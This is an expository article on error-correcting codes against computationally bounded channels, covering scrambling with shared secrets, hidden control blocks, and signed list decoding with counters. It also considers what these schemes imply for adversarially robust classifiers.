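# Error correction against computationally bounded channels, and what it offers robust classification

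## Codes, channels and adversarial inputs: the background

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols change in transmission or storage. The theory began with two models of noise. Claude Shannon's 1948 paper, which founded information theory, treated noise as a random process with known probabilities. In 1950, Richard Hamming assumed only a limit on the number of symbols changed, and looked for codes that survive every pattern of changes within that limit. *A new approach to information theory* (Lipton, 1994) added a third model, in which an adversary chooses the errors, as Hamming's model allows, but has only a realistic amount of computing time. Against such an adversary, some codes tolerate more errors, or carry more data, than any code can in Hamming's model.

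Machine learning has a problem that looks much the same. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph, and small deliberate changes to the input can make many classifiers return the wrong label. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether limiting the attacker's computing power could help here, as it does in error correction. The answer depends on how closely a perturbed input resembles a corrupted codeword, and judging that requires some definitions from coding theory, cryptography and learning theory.

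### Codewords, rate and distance

A message is a string of k symbols from an alphabet of q symbols. In a binary code the symbols are 0 and 1, so q = 2. The encoder maps each message to a codeword, a string of n symbols with n larger than k, and the ratio R = k/n is the rate of the code. At rate 1/2, half of what the sender transmits is redundancy. A code with a lower rate can protect against more errors, and Guruswami (2006), in *Algorithmic Results in List Decoding*, calls the trade-off between rate and error tolerance the central one in the field.

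The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. The minimum distance d of a code is the smallest Hamming distance between the codewords of two different messages. It almost entirely determines how well the code withstands worst-case errors.

A simple code sends every bit three times. The bit 0 becomes 000 and the bit 1 becomes 111, so the rate is 1/3 and d = 3. Suppose 000 is sent. If one symbol flips and 010 arrives, a majority vote still returns 0. If two flip and 011 arrives, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, since 011 is not a codeword, but the majority vote gives the wrong bit. If all three flip, the receiver detects no error because 111 is a codeword.

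The rule is similar for any code with minimum distance d. A receiver who only wants to detect errors checks whether the received string is a codeword. Turning one codeword into another takes at least d changes, so this check detects any pattern of between 1 and d − 1 changes. A receiver who wants to correct errors picks the codeword nearest to the received string. If e symbols changed and a wrong codeword also lay within distance e of the received string, the right and wrong codewords would be within 2e of each other, which is impossible when 2e is smaller than d. Nearest-codeword decoding therefore corrects up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, states that a code that always corrects e errors must have d ≥ 2e + 1, and that any code with d ≥ 2e + 1 has a decoder that corrects e errors, though possibly a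 very slow one. A code can thus detect about twice as many errors as it can correct, which matters later for classifiers that may reject an input.

### The midpoint between two codewords

The limit (d − 1)/2 has nothing to do with clumsy decoders. Suppose the codewords x and x′ belong to messages A and B and differ in four positions out of eight, and that the channel may change two symbols:

```
message A    x    0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1
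                  * *                  2 changes
received     y    1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1
                      * *              2 changes
message B    x′   1 1 1 1 1 0 1 1
```

The string y is two changes away from both x and x′, so it could have come from either. Any rule the receiver follows gives one answer for y (or tosses a coin), and that answer is wrong in one of the two cases. If the sender picks A or B with equal odds and the channel changes the transmitted string to y each time, every decoder errs half the time. More computing time does not help the receiver, because y does not contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

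The midpoint also takes little computation to produce. Given x and x′, the channel only has to copy symbols from x′ into x at half of the positions where they differ. Any difficulty would lie in finding a suitable x′.

### What a channel with unlimited computing power can enforce

The Singleton bound limits how far apart codewords can be, over any alphabet. If the last d − 1 symbols of every codeword are deleted, any two codewords still differ somewhere in the remaining n − d + 1 symbols, because they originally differed in at least d positions. The q^k shortened codewords are therefore distinct, and since only q^(n−d+1) strings of that length exist, k ≤ n − d + 1. A code can correct at most (d − 1)/2 errors, which is therefore at most (n − k)/2, or a fraction (1 − R)/2 of the symbols. This limit is a quarter of the symbols at rate 1/2 and rises towards one half as the rate falls towards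 zero.

Reed–Solomon codes meet this bound exactly. The k message symbols are the coefficients of a polynomial of degree below k, and the codeword lists its values at n fixed points. Two different polynomials of degree below k agree on at most k − 1 points, so their codewords differ in at least n − k + 1 positions. The drawback is that the alphabet needs at least n symbols.

Binary codes face a stricter limit, the Plotkin bound, which comes from an averaging argument. Among M binary strings of length n, if m have a 1 in a given position, then m(M − m) pairs disagree there, which is at most M²/4. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs in all, so an average pair disagrees in at most a fraction M/(2(M − 1)) of the positions, which is barely more than half when M is large. The closest pair disagrees in no more positions than the average. A sharper version holds that among any 2n + 1 binary strings of length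 n, some two differ in fewer than n/2 places. Trevisan states the bound for codes as k being at most about n − 2d + log₂ n.

A binary code of length 1,000 needs d ≥ 401 to correct 200 errors, and the bound then allows at most a little over 200 message bits. To correct 250 errors, the code needs d ≥ 501, and the bound allows fewer than ten message bits. Binary codes of positive rate (where k grows in proportion to n) can therefore decode uniquely only when the fraction of errors is below 1/4.

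The condition "positive rate" matters here, because a code with only two codewords, all zeros and all ones, can correct any number of flips below half its length. It carries a single bit however long it is, so coding theorists have little use for it, but a classifier with two labels is in a rather similar position.

### Random noise, and the size of the gap

Shannon's model is far kinder. The binary symmetric channel flips each bit independently with probability p. Its capacity, the highest rate at which the chance of a decoding error can still vanish as n grows, is 1 − H(p), where H is the binary entropy function:

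H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

A counting argument explains the formula. Random noise flips close to pn bits, and there are about 2^(nH(p)) ways to choose them, so each codeword needs its own set of about 2^(nH(p)) received strings. There are 2^n strings in total, which leaves room for about 2^(n(1−H(p))) codewords.

The capacity is about 0.5 at p = 0.11, 0.19 at p = 0.25 and 0.03 at p = 0.4. For worst-case errors, by contrast, Guruswami and Smith (2018) note in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* that the achievable rate is zero for every p from 1/4 upwards. Below 1/4, the worst-case rate is positive but smaller than the capacity. The difference is due to received strings that lie as close to a wrong codeword as to the right one, such as midpoints between codewords. With a good code, random noise almost never produces such a string, while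 a malicious channel chooses its errors to produce one.

Guruswami and Smith give a reason not to design codes only for random noise, which is that codes tuned to one noise model tend to break when the noise changes. For example, certain codes that reach the capacity of the binary symmetric channel fail badly when errors come in long bursts. Ideally, a code would combine the rate of Shannon's model with the generality of Hamming's.

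### List decoding

A decoder can handle errors beyond half the distance if it is allowed to return more than one message. A list decoder returns every message whose codeword lies within some radius of the received string. If the transmitted codeword is within that radius, the list includes the true message. Given the midpoint y above, a list decoder of radius 2 returns both A and B.

List decoding is useful only if the list is short and the decoder is fast, and many codes meet both conditions well beyond the unique-decoding limit. For any fixed ε > 0, there are binary codes of positive rate that can be list-decoded efficiently at error fractions up to 1/2 − ε, with list length depending on ε but not on n. For Reed–Solomon codes of rate R, an efficient algorithm works up to an error fraction of 1 − √R. This is 50% at rate 1/4, compared with 37.5% for unique decoding, and 80% at rate 0.04,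 compared with 48%. In principle, list decoding even closes the gap between worst-case errors and random noise. According to Guruswami and Smith, some binary codes with rate within ε of 1 − H(p) tolerate a fraction p of worst-case errors with lists of size proportional to 1/ε, but constructing such codes efficiently is, in their description, a major open problem.

List decoding can return several candidate messages without showing which one the sender meant. The receiver needs something outside the code to identify the right one. In *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, Micali, Peikert and colleagues have the sender sign each message before encoding it, so that the receiver can discard unsigned candidates.

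### A channel with limited computing time

A bounded channel is an algorithm that receives the codeword and changes at most a fraction ρ of its symbols, choosing which ones, as Hamming's channel does. Unlike Hamming's channel, it must finish in polynomial time. Its running time may grow like n², n³ or some other fixed power of n, but not like 2^n, which is roughly what a search through all possible strings would take. The channel's designer may know the code in full.

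In *Worst Case Complexity*, Lipton (2009) recalled why he had modelled the channel as computationally bounded. Noise comes mostly from physical effects such as sunspots and reflected signals, and he found it hard to believe that such a process reads the whole codeword and computes without limit before choosing which bits to corrupt. He also considered independent coin flips too mild a model, so he chose an intermediate one, in which the channel is an adversary that runs a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

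Micali and colleagues go further and assume that any natural process can be computed efficiently, which would make every real channel computationally bounded. This is a fairly modest assumption about physics. A guarantee against all polynomial-time channels would then cover random flips, bursts and deliberate sabotage. In one variant, Guruswami and Smith limit the channel's running time to a fixed power of n, chosen in advance, and let the encoder and decoder run for longer than the channel.

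Limiting the channel's computing time does not, by itself, stop it from moving a codeword halfway to another. If the encoding rule is public and the encoder uses nothing secret, the channel can encode a different message and push the transmitted codeword halfway towards the result. Guruswami and Smith prove that, when sender and receiver have arranged nothing beforehand, a very simple channel of this type defeats unique decoding at every positive rate once the error fraction exceeds 1/4. This channel processes the bits one at a time and needs only enough memory to count its changes. Any code that corrects errors beyond 1/4 must therefore rely on something the channel cannot obtain, such as a secret key or a string that is infeasible to compute. The second option is possible because the channel's computing time is limited. Below 1/4, one can instead look for a higher rate at the same error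 fraction.

### The cryptographic tools

The strings that are infeasible to compute come from cryptography, where a probability is called "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. An attacker whose chance of success is negligible still has almost no chance after polynomially many attempts.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(z) for a random z, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that maps to f(z). Multiplication of two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so results that rely on them are conditional. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

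In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key attaches a short string, the signature, to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid for that message. The scheme is secure if a polynomial-time attacker who has seen valid signatures on messages of its choice has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a new message. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions exist. An attacker with unlimited time can always forge a signature by trying every possible string until one passes the check, so these schemes are secure only against attackers with limited computing power.

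A collision-resistant hash function compresses long inputs to short digests. Some inputs must share a digest, because there are more inputs than digests, but finding two that do is computationally infeasible. *Detecting and Correcting Computationally Bounded Errors* (Silbak and Wichs, 2025) shows that self-seeded codes, whose encoder picks a public random string that the decoder need not know beforehand, imply collision-resistant hashing.

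Proofs in this area work by reduction. One assumes that a bounded channel can defeat the code, then uses that channel to build an algorithm that breaks a cryptographic tool. In the proof by Micali and colleagues, this algorithm is a signature forger. It runs the channel, simulates both the sender and the receiver, and obtains the signatures it needs from the signing service that the security definition allows. When the channel causes a wrong decoding, the decoder's list must contain a validly signed text that the sender never signed, and the forger outputs that text and its signature. If forgery is infeasible, no such channel can exist. The proof applies to every bounded channel because it makes no assumption about how the channel chooses its errors.

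### Classifiers, budgets and two kinds of risk

In the learning setting, an input x and its correct label y are drawn together from a distribution. The ordinary risk of a classifier h is the probability that h(x) ≠ y for such a pair. The perturbation budget b is the largest change the attacker may make. Garg and colleagues measure it by default in Hamming distance, as coding theory does. Other work on images often allows a small change to every pixel instead, which makes the comparison with codes less direct.

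Garg and colleagues define an attack as a cryptographic-style game. A challenger trains the classifier and draws a fresh pair (x, y). The attacker receives the pair, may query the classifier and draw more samples from the distribution, and returns an input x′. An attacker who changes the input wins if x′ is within distance b of x and the classifier neither rejects x′ as tampered nor labels it y. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins if the classifier mislabels or rejects it. If rejecting an unchanged input did not count as an error, a classifier that rejected many honest inputs could have a lower risk under attack than without an attack.

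Adversarial risk is the probability that the best attacker within the budget wins, with no limit on computation. For a classifier that never rejects, it equals the probability that some x′ within distance b of x has h(x′) ≠ y. A family of classifiers has computational risk at most r if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most r plus a negligible amount. If 40% of inputs have a misclassified neighbour within the budget, but efficient attackers can find one for only 5%, the classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.40 and a computational risk of 0.05. Coding theory offers hope that a gap of this kind can be proved.

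Under this definition, the correct output on x′ is the label of the original x. Other definitions require h(x′) to differ from the true label of x′ itself, and a stricter version also requires x and x′ to have the same true label. For ordinary images and small budgets, the definitions agree, since a slightly altered cat is still a cat. They differ near a midpoint, where the true label of x′ may be unclear or may not exist. Decoding always follows the first convention, because the correct output is the message the sender sent, whatever the received string looks like.

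*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an early negative result for product distributions, in which every coordinate of the input varies independently of the others. If the classifier already errs on a constant fraction of such inputs, a polynomial-time attack finds misclassified neighbours at a Hamming distance on the order of √n. For an input of 10,000 coordinates, that means changing at most a few hundred of them, if the constant is small. Limiting the attacker's computing time therefore gives no protection on these distributions when the attacker may change more coordinates than that. Codewords are very different from samples of a product distribution, because redundancy makes some symbols depend on others. The result therefore doesn't rule out the analogy with codes, but it does suggest that robustness against computationally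 bounded attackers must depend partly on structure in the input.

### A hypothesis about codes and classifiers

Lipton ended his account of bounded channels by asking whether the method works outside information theory, and said he did not know. For classification, his question becomes the hypothesis that each item on the left of the table below has a counterpart on the right that behaves like it in the respects that matter for robustness. One reason to doubt this is that a message usually has one codeword, or a family of them that the encoder knows how to generate, while a label such as "cat" covers countless pictures that no encoder produced. Testing the pairing in a given case requires asking who encodes the input, what the attacker does not know or cannot compute, which limit the scheme beats, and by how much.

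| In coding | In classification | What has to hold for the pairing to work |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Label | The label is fixed before the attack and remains the right answer after it |
| Codeword | Clean input | Clean inputs with different labels lie far apart, and their parts depend on one another in a way the classifier can check |
| Channel | Attacker | The attacker keeps to a known budget and cannot feasibly produce a convincing input of another class within it |
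| Decoder | Classifier | The classifier can exploit whatever the attacker lacks, and does so in reasonable time |

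## Two early schemes: a shared secret, and a decoder with more computing time than the channel

The earliest codes for bounded channels rely on a secret that the sender and receiver share. Lipton proposed the first one in 1994, and Gopalan, Lipton and Ding extended the idea in a 2004 manuscript. The sender uses the secret to scramble each codeword before transmission, so the channel cannot usefully choose where to place its errors. Guruswami and Smith introduced a second family of codes in 2010. These codes need no shared secret, but they work only against channels with less computing time than the decoder.

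### Scrambling a codeword

The sender and receiver agree in advance on a random permutation of the n bit positions and a mask of n random bits, and keep both secret from the channel. The sender encodes the message with an ordinary code for random noise, reorders the bits using the permutation, and flips each bit where the mask has a 1. The receiver flips the same bits back, restores the original order, and runs the ordinary decoder.

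Take the code that sends every bit three times, and the message 1000. The channel may change two of the twelve symbols:

```
encode         111 000 000 000
permute        0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0
mask           1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 1
transmit       1 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
               * *                        2 changes
receive        0 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1
remove mask    1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0
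restore order  111 100 100 000
```

Without scrambling, a channel that changes the first two symbols always causes an error in the first message bit, because both symbols are copies of it. Here the same two changes affect copies of different bits, and the majority votes still give 1000. Any two positions the channel picks hold copies of the same bit with probability 2/11, or about 18%. This failure rate is high, but long codes designed for random noise bring it close to zero.

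The permutation alone would not be enough. The reordered string in the example has three 1s and nine 0s, so a channel that reads it could corrupt two copies of the first bit by flipping any two of the 1s. The mask prevents this by hiding which positions held the 1s.

*Explicit List-Decodable Codes with Optimal Rate for Computationally Bounded Channels* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2016) splits the general argument into two steps. The first assumes that the channel must fix its error pattern before it sees the codeword. When the receiver undoes the permutation, the errors move to random positions, much as if a binary symmetric channel had caused them, so a decoder for random noise can correct them. The second step covers a real channel, which sees the codeword first. A random mask turns every codeword into a uniformly random string, whatever the message and the permutation, so the codeword reveals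 nothing about the permutation. The channel's errors therefore still move to random positions when the receiver undoes the permutation.

The benefit is large at an error fraction of p = 0.3, where unique decoding is impossible at any positive rate if the channel is unbounded and knows the code. Correcting 3,000 errors in a code of length 10,000 requires a minimum distance of 6,001. By the averaging argument behind the Plotkin bound, any six strings of that length include two that differ in at most 6,000 positions, so the code can have at most five codewords. The capacity for random noise at the same p is 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.119, so a scrambled codeword of length 10,000 can carry somewhat under 1,190 bits.

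With Reed–Solomon codes, the gain from scrambling depends on the rate R. According to Micali and colleagues, the scheme of Gopalan, Lipton and Ding corrects an error fraction up to the smaller of 1 − √R and 1 − 2R. At rate 0.04 this limit is 80%, the same as for list decoding, but the scheme returns a single answer. At rate 0.3 the limit is 40%, against 35% for ordinary unique decoding. From rate 1/3 upwards, scrambling offers no improvement over unique decoding.

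### What the secret does, and what the time limit does

The argument so far has not used the limit on the channel's running time. Micali and colleagues make this objection to all the earlier schemes, which work just as well against an unbounded channel if there is enough shared randomness. Bounding the channel only shortens the key, though it does so considerably. Writing down a random permutation of 10,000 positions takes about 118,000 bits, and the mask takes another 10,000, for a message of under 1,190 bits.

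Lipton shortened the key with a pseudorandom generator, so the parties need to share only short random seeds. The generator stretches a seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits with more than negligible advantage. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist.

The proof is again a reduction. If some bounded channel prevents decoding when the mask comes from the generator, one can build a test that feeds a string to this channel, records which positions the channel changes, and checks whether the decoder would correct those errors. The decoder nearly always succeeds if the string is random, and fails noticeably more often if the string is a codeword masked with the generator's output. The test therefore distinguishes that output from random bits, which contradicts the assumption that the generator is pseudorandom. Since the test runs both the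 channel and the decoder, the generator must be secure against computations at least as long as the two together.

Some of the shortening requires no computational assumption. Smith (2006), in *Scrambling Adversarial Errors Using Few Random Bits*, used a random permutation from a t-wise independent family, which moves any t positions as a fully random permutation would, with t growing more slowly than n. Galil, Lipton, Yu and Yung instead limited the channel's memory to grow only like log n. Noam Nisan had already built a pseudorandom generator that provably fools such channels, so their scheme doesn't depend on one-way functions.

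In Langberg's private codes, from 2004, the key picks out a secret subset of the codewords, and the receiver decodes to the nearest codeword in that subset. Langberg proved that, against a computationally unbounded channel, the necessary and sufficient key length is proportional to log n + log(1/ν), where n is the codeword length and ν is the permitted probability of failure. For codewords of 10,000 bits and a failure probability of one in a million, the sum is about 33 bits, before multiplying by a constant. The result mainly shows that such codes exist and does not provide fast algorithms. With a shared secret, limiting the channel's computing time therefore allows a short key to be combined with an efficient decoder.

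A shared key also gets used up, because reusing part of it gives the channel information about the scrambling and may let it place later errors less randomly. Micali and colleagues point out that both parties must therefore keep track of which part of the key comes next, and that if a lost transmission leaves them at different places in the key, later messages decode incorrectly.

A classifier can also keep a secret, such as a random permutation of an image's pixels. But in these schemes the sender applies the secret before the channel chooses its errors, and nobody does this for a photograph. If the classifier permutes the pixels after the attack, the attacker's changes move with the pixels they altered, so the permutation doesn't make the attack any more random.

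### Hiding the secret inside the codeword

In *Strong Codes For Weak Channels* (2010), Lipton wrote that the major advance in Guruswami and Smith's work was removing the shared secret. The obvious way to do this is to send the secret along with the message, but he warned that this takes great care. The receiver must be able to find the secret within the codeword without the channel finding it too, because the channel could then concentrate its errors there.

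Guruswami and Smith use an encoder that makes fresh random choices for every message and reveals them to neither the channel nor the decoder. Without this randomness, a limit on the channel's computing time would achieve nothing. A deterministic encoder always sends the same codeword for a given message, and a channel built to attack that message could have the worst error pattern wired in. The encoder works as follows:

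1. It chooses three random seeds, which determine a permutation, a mask and a set of block positions.
2. It encodes the message with a code for random noise, permutes and masks the result, and cuts it into short blocks.
3. It encodes the three seeds with a Reed–Solomon code of low rate. It then puts each symbol of the result, labelled with its place in the Reed–Solomon codeword, into a "control block", using a small randomised code whose output looks random to the channel.
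4. It inserts the control blocks among the message blocks at the chosen positions.

The control blocks take up only a small fraction of the codeword, so they reduce the rate only slightly. Both kinds of block look random to the channel, and Guruswami and Smith prove in their "Hiding Lemma" that the whole codeword does too. Therefore, no sufficiently short test can distinguish the channel's errors from the errors it would make on a random string, which cannot depend on where the control blocks are.

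This is enough to recover a fair share of the control blocks. With p = 0.3, at least one block in seven has an error fraction of 0.35 or less, since otherwise the overall error fraction would exceed 0.3. Because the control blocks are in random, hidden positions, about the same share of them, or more, should have an error fraction that low. The Reed–Solomon code has a low enough rate to recover the seeds from those blocks.

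The decoder is not given the positions of the control blocks, so it treats every block as a candidate. It tries all possible contents of a control block, keeps those whose encoding is close to the received block, and passes them to a Reed–Solomon list decoder, which returns a short list of possible seeds. For each seed, the decoder removes the mask, restores the order and decodes the message.

For every p below 1/2, the rate comes within any chosen ε of 1 − H(p), and the list's length is at most polynomial in 1/ε. At p = 0.3 the rate is again close to 0.119, now without a shared secret, but the receiver gets a list of messages instead of one. Codes with this rate and short lists exist even against unbounded channels, so Guruswami and Smith overcame only a limit of the known algorithms. Efficient codes that do as well against unbounded channels may yet be found.

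### A channel too weak to run the decoder

The scheme depends on the channel being unable to run the decoder's search through possible control blocks. The channel is a circuit of size at most about n^c, for a fixed constant c, and the decoder runs for longer. A channel that could run the same search would easily find the control blocks, because in an uncorrupted codeword each one is an exact output of the small code, which a random-looking message block almost never is. The channel could then overwrite all the control blocks using only a small part of its error budget.

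In Guruswami and Smith's construction, the decoder tries every possible value of the random seed behind each control block. There are about T¹⁰ values, where T is slightly more than the channel's size. For a channel of size n² and a codeword of 1,000 bits, that is at least 10⁶⁰ attempts. A tighter proof could probably lower the exponent, but Shaltiel and Silbak note that this approach can be proven secure only against channels too weak to run the decoder.

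The shared-secret scheme does not need a decoder with more computing time than the channel. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its generator's output from random bits, so an encoder and decoder that run in time n³ can withstand a channel that runs in time n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰. In 2016, Shaltiel and Silbak left open whether a code without a shared secret could do the same at a rate near 1 − H(p). Later papers, including *Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world*, gave codes with a fixed running time and no shared secret.

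The designers of a Guruswami–Smith code must also choose part of it at random and publish the choice. Nearly every choice gives a good code, but they cannot efficiently check a particular one. Shaltiel and Silbak removed this step by assuming that some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. They also explain why some assumption of this type is unavoidable. A channel with exponential time can try every permitted error pattern until one defeats the decoder. If a code resists all circuits of size n^c but not this channel, then the search is an exponential-time problem that circuits of size n^c cannot solve.

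A channel can be weaker than the decoder in circuit depth instead of computing time. Shaltiel and Silbak also built codes against constant-depth circuits, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers of gates. These circuits may have more than polynomially many gates, while the encoder and decoder run in a fixed polynomial time. The channel can therefore be far larger than the decoder but still too shallow to run it. The codes work only for small p, apparently up to just under 1/12.

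### Why the decoder returns a list

A channel that cannot find the real control blocks can still insert false ones containing its own seeds. The decoder then has several plausible sets of seeds and cannot tell which came from the encoder. No design can avoid this problem when the error fraction exceeds 1/4, because unique decoding at a positive rate is then impossible.

The proof by Guruswami and Smith uses a "swapping channel", which holds a codeword s for a randomly chosen message. At each position, it tosses a coin and outputs either the transmitted symbol or the corresponding symbol of s. Swapping the transmitted codeword with s would leave the distribution of the output unchanged, so the decoder errs about half the time. Two random codewords differ in at most half their positions on average, and the channel changes about half of those, so it makes at most n/4 changes on average.

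The channel can stay within a strict budget of (1/4 + ν)n changes by counting its changes and stopping at the limit. It still causes a decoding error with probability at least about ν/2, which is 2.5% at p = 0.3 and does not shrink as the code gets longer. The encoder's private randomness does not prevent this, because whoever builds the channel can run the same encoder with other random choices and store the output. A secret shared with the receiver does help, because anyone without it cannot produce a valid s.

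The impossibility result does not apply to channels that must fix their error pattern before seeing the codeword. For these channels, Guruswami and Smith achieve unique decoding at rates near 1 − H(p) for every p below 1/2, with no shared secret and no computational assumption. If the channel does see the codeword and p exceeds 1/4, the receiver is left with a list of candidate messages, unless the sender signs each message before encoding it.

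In 2016, when Shaltiel and Silbak wrote, it was still unknown whether such channels allow unique decoding at these rates for p below 1/4. They later showed that it is possible for every such p. In 2021 they gave codes with rates near 1 − H(p) against channels with limited memory, and in 2022 they did the same for circuits of size n^c, again with a published random string. At p = 0.1 the rate is about 0.53, while the Gilbert–Varshamov bound, the classical guarantee for unique decoding against an unbounded channel, gives 1 − H(0.2), or about 0.28.

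### An attacker who can run the classifier

In machine learning, the classifier corresponds to the decoder, and an attacker with a copy of the model can run it. Many standard attacks run it repeatedly, using the model's gradients to find a small change that produces a wrong label. An attacker without a copy can usually still submit inputs and see the answers, as Garg and colleagues' attack game allows, so the model's owner runs the classifier for the attacker. A guarantee like Guruswami and Smith's would not hold in either case.

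Giving the classifier more computing time is unlikely to restore the guarantee. The second scheme's decoder has more computing time than the channel, but a deployed classifier has to answer quickly, while an attacker may work for days on a single input. To stop the attacker from running the classifier, its owner would have to withhold its answers as well as its weights, which would leave it with few uses. Codes that remain secure when the channel can run the decoder are more promising for classifiers, because only the encoder has to hold any secret they need.

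## Signing each message before encoding it

The codes in the previous section need either a secret that both sides share or a decoder with more computing time than the channel. In 2005, Micali and colleagues removed both requirements with a scheme in which only the sender has a secret. The channel can have all the information the receiver has, and more computing time, as long as that time is polynomial. Similarly, classification could tolerate an attacker with a full copy of the classifier, provided someone signs the inputs before the attack.

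The scheme uses a digital signature to pick out the sender's message from the candidates that a list decoder returns. In a method Guruswami proposed in 2003, the sender instead transmits a short hash of the codeword over a second, noise-free channel, and the receiver keeps the candidate that matches the hash. Peikert (2006), in *Cryptographic Error Correction*, points out that this fails if an adversary controlling the noisy channel learns the hash before choosing the errors, because the adversary can then tailor the errors to the hash. A signature can be sent openly because seeing it does not help anyone sign a different message.

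### The scheme

The sender generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key, and publishes the verification key. The receiver needs one error-free copy of the published key. The sender also keeps a counter, which starts at zero. Each transmission then works as follows:

1. The sender appends the current counter value t to the message m and signs the two together, which produces a signature σ.
2. It encodes m, t and σ as a single string, using a code that has an efficient list decoder, and adds one to the counter.
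3. The receiver list-decodes what arrives. Each candidate on the list consists of a message, a counter value and a signature.
4. The receiver discards every candidate whose signature fails the check with the public key.
5. Among the remaining candidates, it outputs the message with the highest counter value.

Suppose the sender transmits the order "sell" with counter value 42, having sent "buy" with counter value 17 some time earlier. After heavy corruption, the receiver's list might look like this:

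```
message   counter   signature   outcome
sell      42        valid       output
buy       17        valid       rejected, lower counter
buy       43        invalid     rejected, bad signature
```

The channel made up the last candidate but could not sign it. The candidate with counter value 17 has a genuine signature because the sender signed that order.

The signature and the counter take space from the message, but the loss is small for long messages. Micali and colleagues use √k of the code's k message symbols for each. When k = 10,000, each takes 100 symbols, which leaves 9,800 for the message. This 2% loss shrinks towards zero as k grows. Peikert also considers signatures whose length is a fixed fraction of the message length. These give a stronger security guarantee at any particular length, but the loss of rate doesn't shrink as messages get longer. If the signature and the counter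 are each 5% as long as the message, the rate falls from R to R/1.1.

### Why the message and signature share a codeword

Errors can damage the signature as well as the message, so both need protection. Micali and colleagues state that the obvious design, encoding the signature separately and sending its codeword after the message's, brings no improvement, even if both codes are list-decodable. They omit their analysis, but a short calculation shows the difficulty.

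The channel can put all its errors into one of the two codewords. If a binary transmission has 1,000 bits, the shorter codeword has at most 500. Replacing it with random bits changes about 250 of them and destroys everything it carried. A receiver that needs both codewords therefore fails at an error fraction of about 1/4, the limit the scheme was supposed to beat.

Larger alphabets have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 symbols carry a 90-symbol message and a very short signature, encoded as two codewords of lengths n₁ and n₂. The message part can survive at most n₁ − 90 errors, since at least 90 symbols must arrive intact to convey the message. The signature part can survive fewer than n₂ errors. These two limits add up to at most 910, so the smaller one is at most 455. Unique decoding against an unbounded channel already reaches an error fraction of 0.455 at this rate.

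A single codeword has no short part for the channel to attack. The list decoder recovers the message, the counter and the signature together, as long as the total number of errors stays within its decoding radius.

### Why the sender keeps a counter

If the signed messages had no counter, the channel could defeat the scheme without forging a signature. It could store the codeword for "buy", wait until the sender transmits "sell", and move the new codeword halfway towards the stored one. Both orders would then appear on the receiver's list with valid signatures, and the receiver could not tell which was current.

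The counter lets the receiver choose the message with counter value 42 over the one with 17. To displace the current message, the channel would need a valid signature on a counter value of 43 or more, or on a different message with counter value 42, and the sender has never produced either.

The counter only has to increase with each message, so a timestamp also works, and the sender's clock need not agree with any other clock. Micali and colleagues compare the scheme to the old advice to date and sign one's letters. The receiver stores nothing between messages, so if it misses some, later ones still decode correctly, unlike with scrambling. One public key and one counter are enough for any number of receivers.

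*Transparent error correcting in a computationally bounded world* points out that, with the counter, the guarantee holds only if the channel finishes corrupting each codeword before it sees a later one. This assumption is reasonable for a radio link but not for a hard disk, where an old file can suffer damage long after the sender has written newer ones. A malicious channel could move the old codeword towards a newer one, and the receiver would choose the newer message because its counter value is higher. Several servers that send under the same key would also have to coordinate their counters, which could be slow or impossible.

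The two early accounts of the scheme also differ in what the channel may do to whole messages. In the 2005 model, the channel must deliver a corrupted version of each message before requesting the next. Peikert lets it drop messages without telling the receiver, and the scheme works unchanged. If the channel can also reorder messages, Micali and colleagues say that similar guarantees are possible when the receiver keeps some state of its own.

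### Turning a wrong decoding into a forgery

The proof begins with a game between the channel and the scheme. The channel receives the public key, then repeatedly chooses a message, obtains its codeword from the sender, and delivers the codeword with at most the permitted number of errors. It wins if the receiver ever outputs the wrong message. The channel chooses the messages because a real attacker may influence what the sender transmits, and some messages may be easier to corrupt than others.

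Now suppose that some polynomial-time channel wins this game with more than negligible probability. A forger with the public key and access to a signing service can then use the channel to obtain a valid signature on a text that the service never signed:

1. It starts the channel and gives it the public key. When the channel chooses a message m, the forger asks the service to sign m with the current counter value t. It encodes m, t and the signature, and passes the codeword to the channel.
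2. When the channel returns a corrupted string, the forger list-decodes it and checks every signature on the list, just as the receiver would.
3. If a candidate with a valid signature has a counter value above t, or has the value t but a message other than m, the forger outputs that candidate and stops. Otherwise, it adds one to the counter and continues.

The channel receives exactly the same inputs as in the real game, so it wins just as often. Every win also produces a forgery. The channel stays within its error budget, so the list always contains the true message m with its counter value t and valid signature. The receiver can therefore err only if another validly signed candidate has a counter value above t, or has the value t and a different message. The service has signed nothing with a counter value above t and only m with the value t, so the candidate is a forgery in both cases.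 If forging signatures is infeasible, no polynomial-time channel can win with more than negligible probability.

The argument also relies on the counter never running out of values. In a binary code with k = 10,000, a counter of √k bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. In general, the number of values grows faster than any polynomial in k, so a polynomial-time channel cannot use them all up.

The forger succeeds as often as the channel but needs more computing time. If the channel requests 1,000 messages and each list has 20 candidates, the forger performs 1,000 list decodings and up to 20,000 signature checks. Peikert notes that the forger could instead examine one transmission chosen at random, which takes less time but reduces its chance of success by a factor of up to 1,000. Both versions prove the same theorem about polynomial-time channels, but the difference affects the choice of key length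 for a real system.

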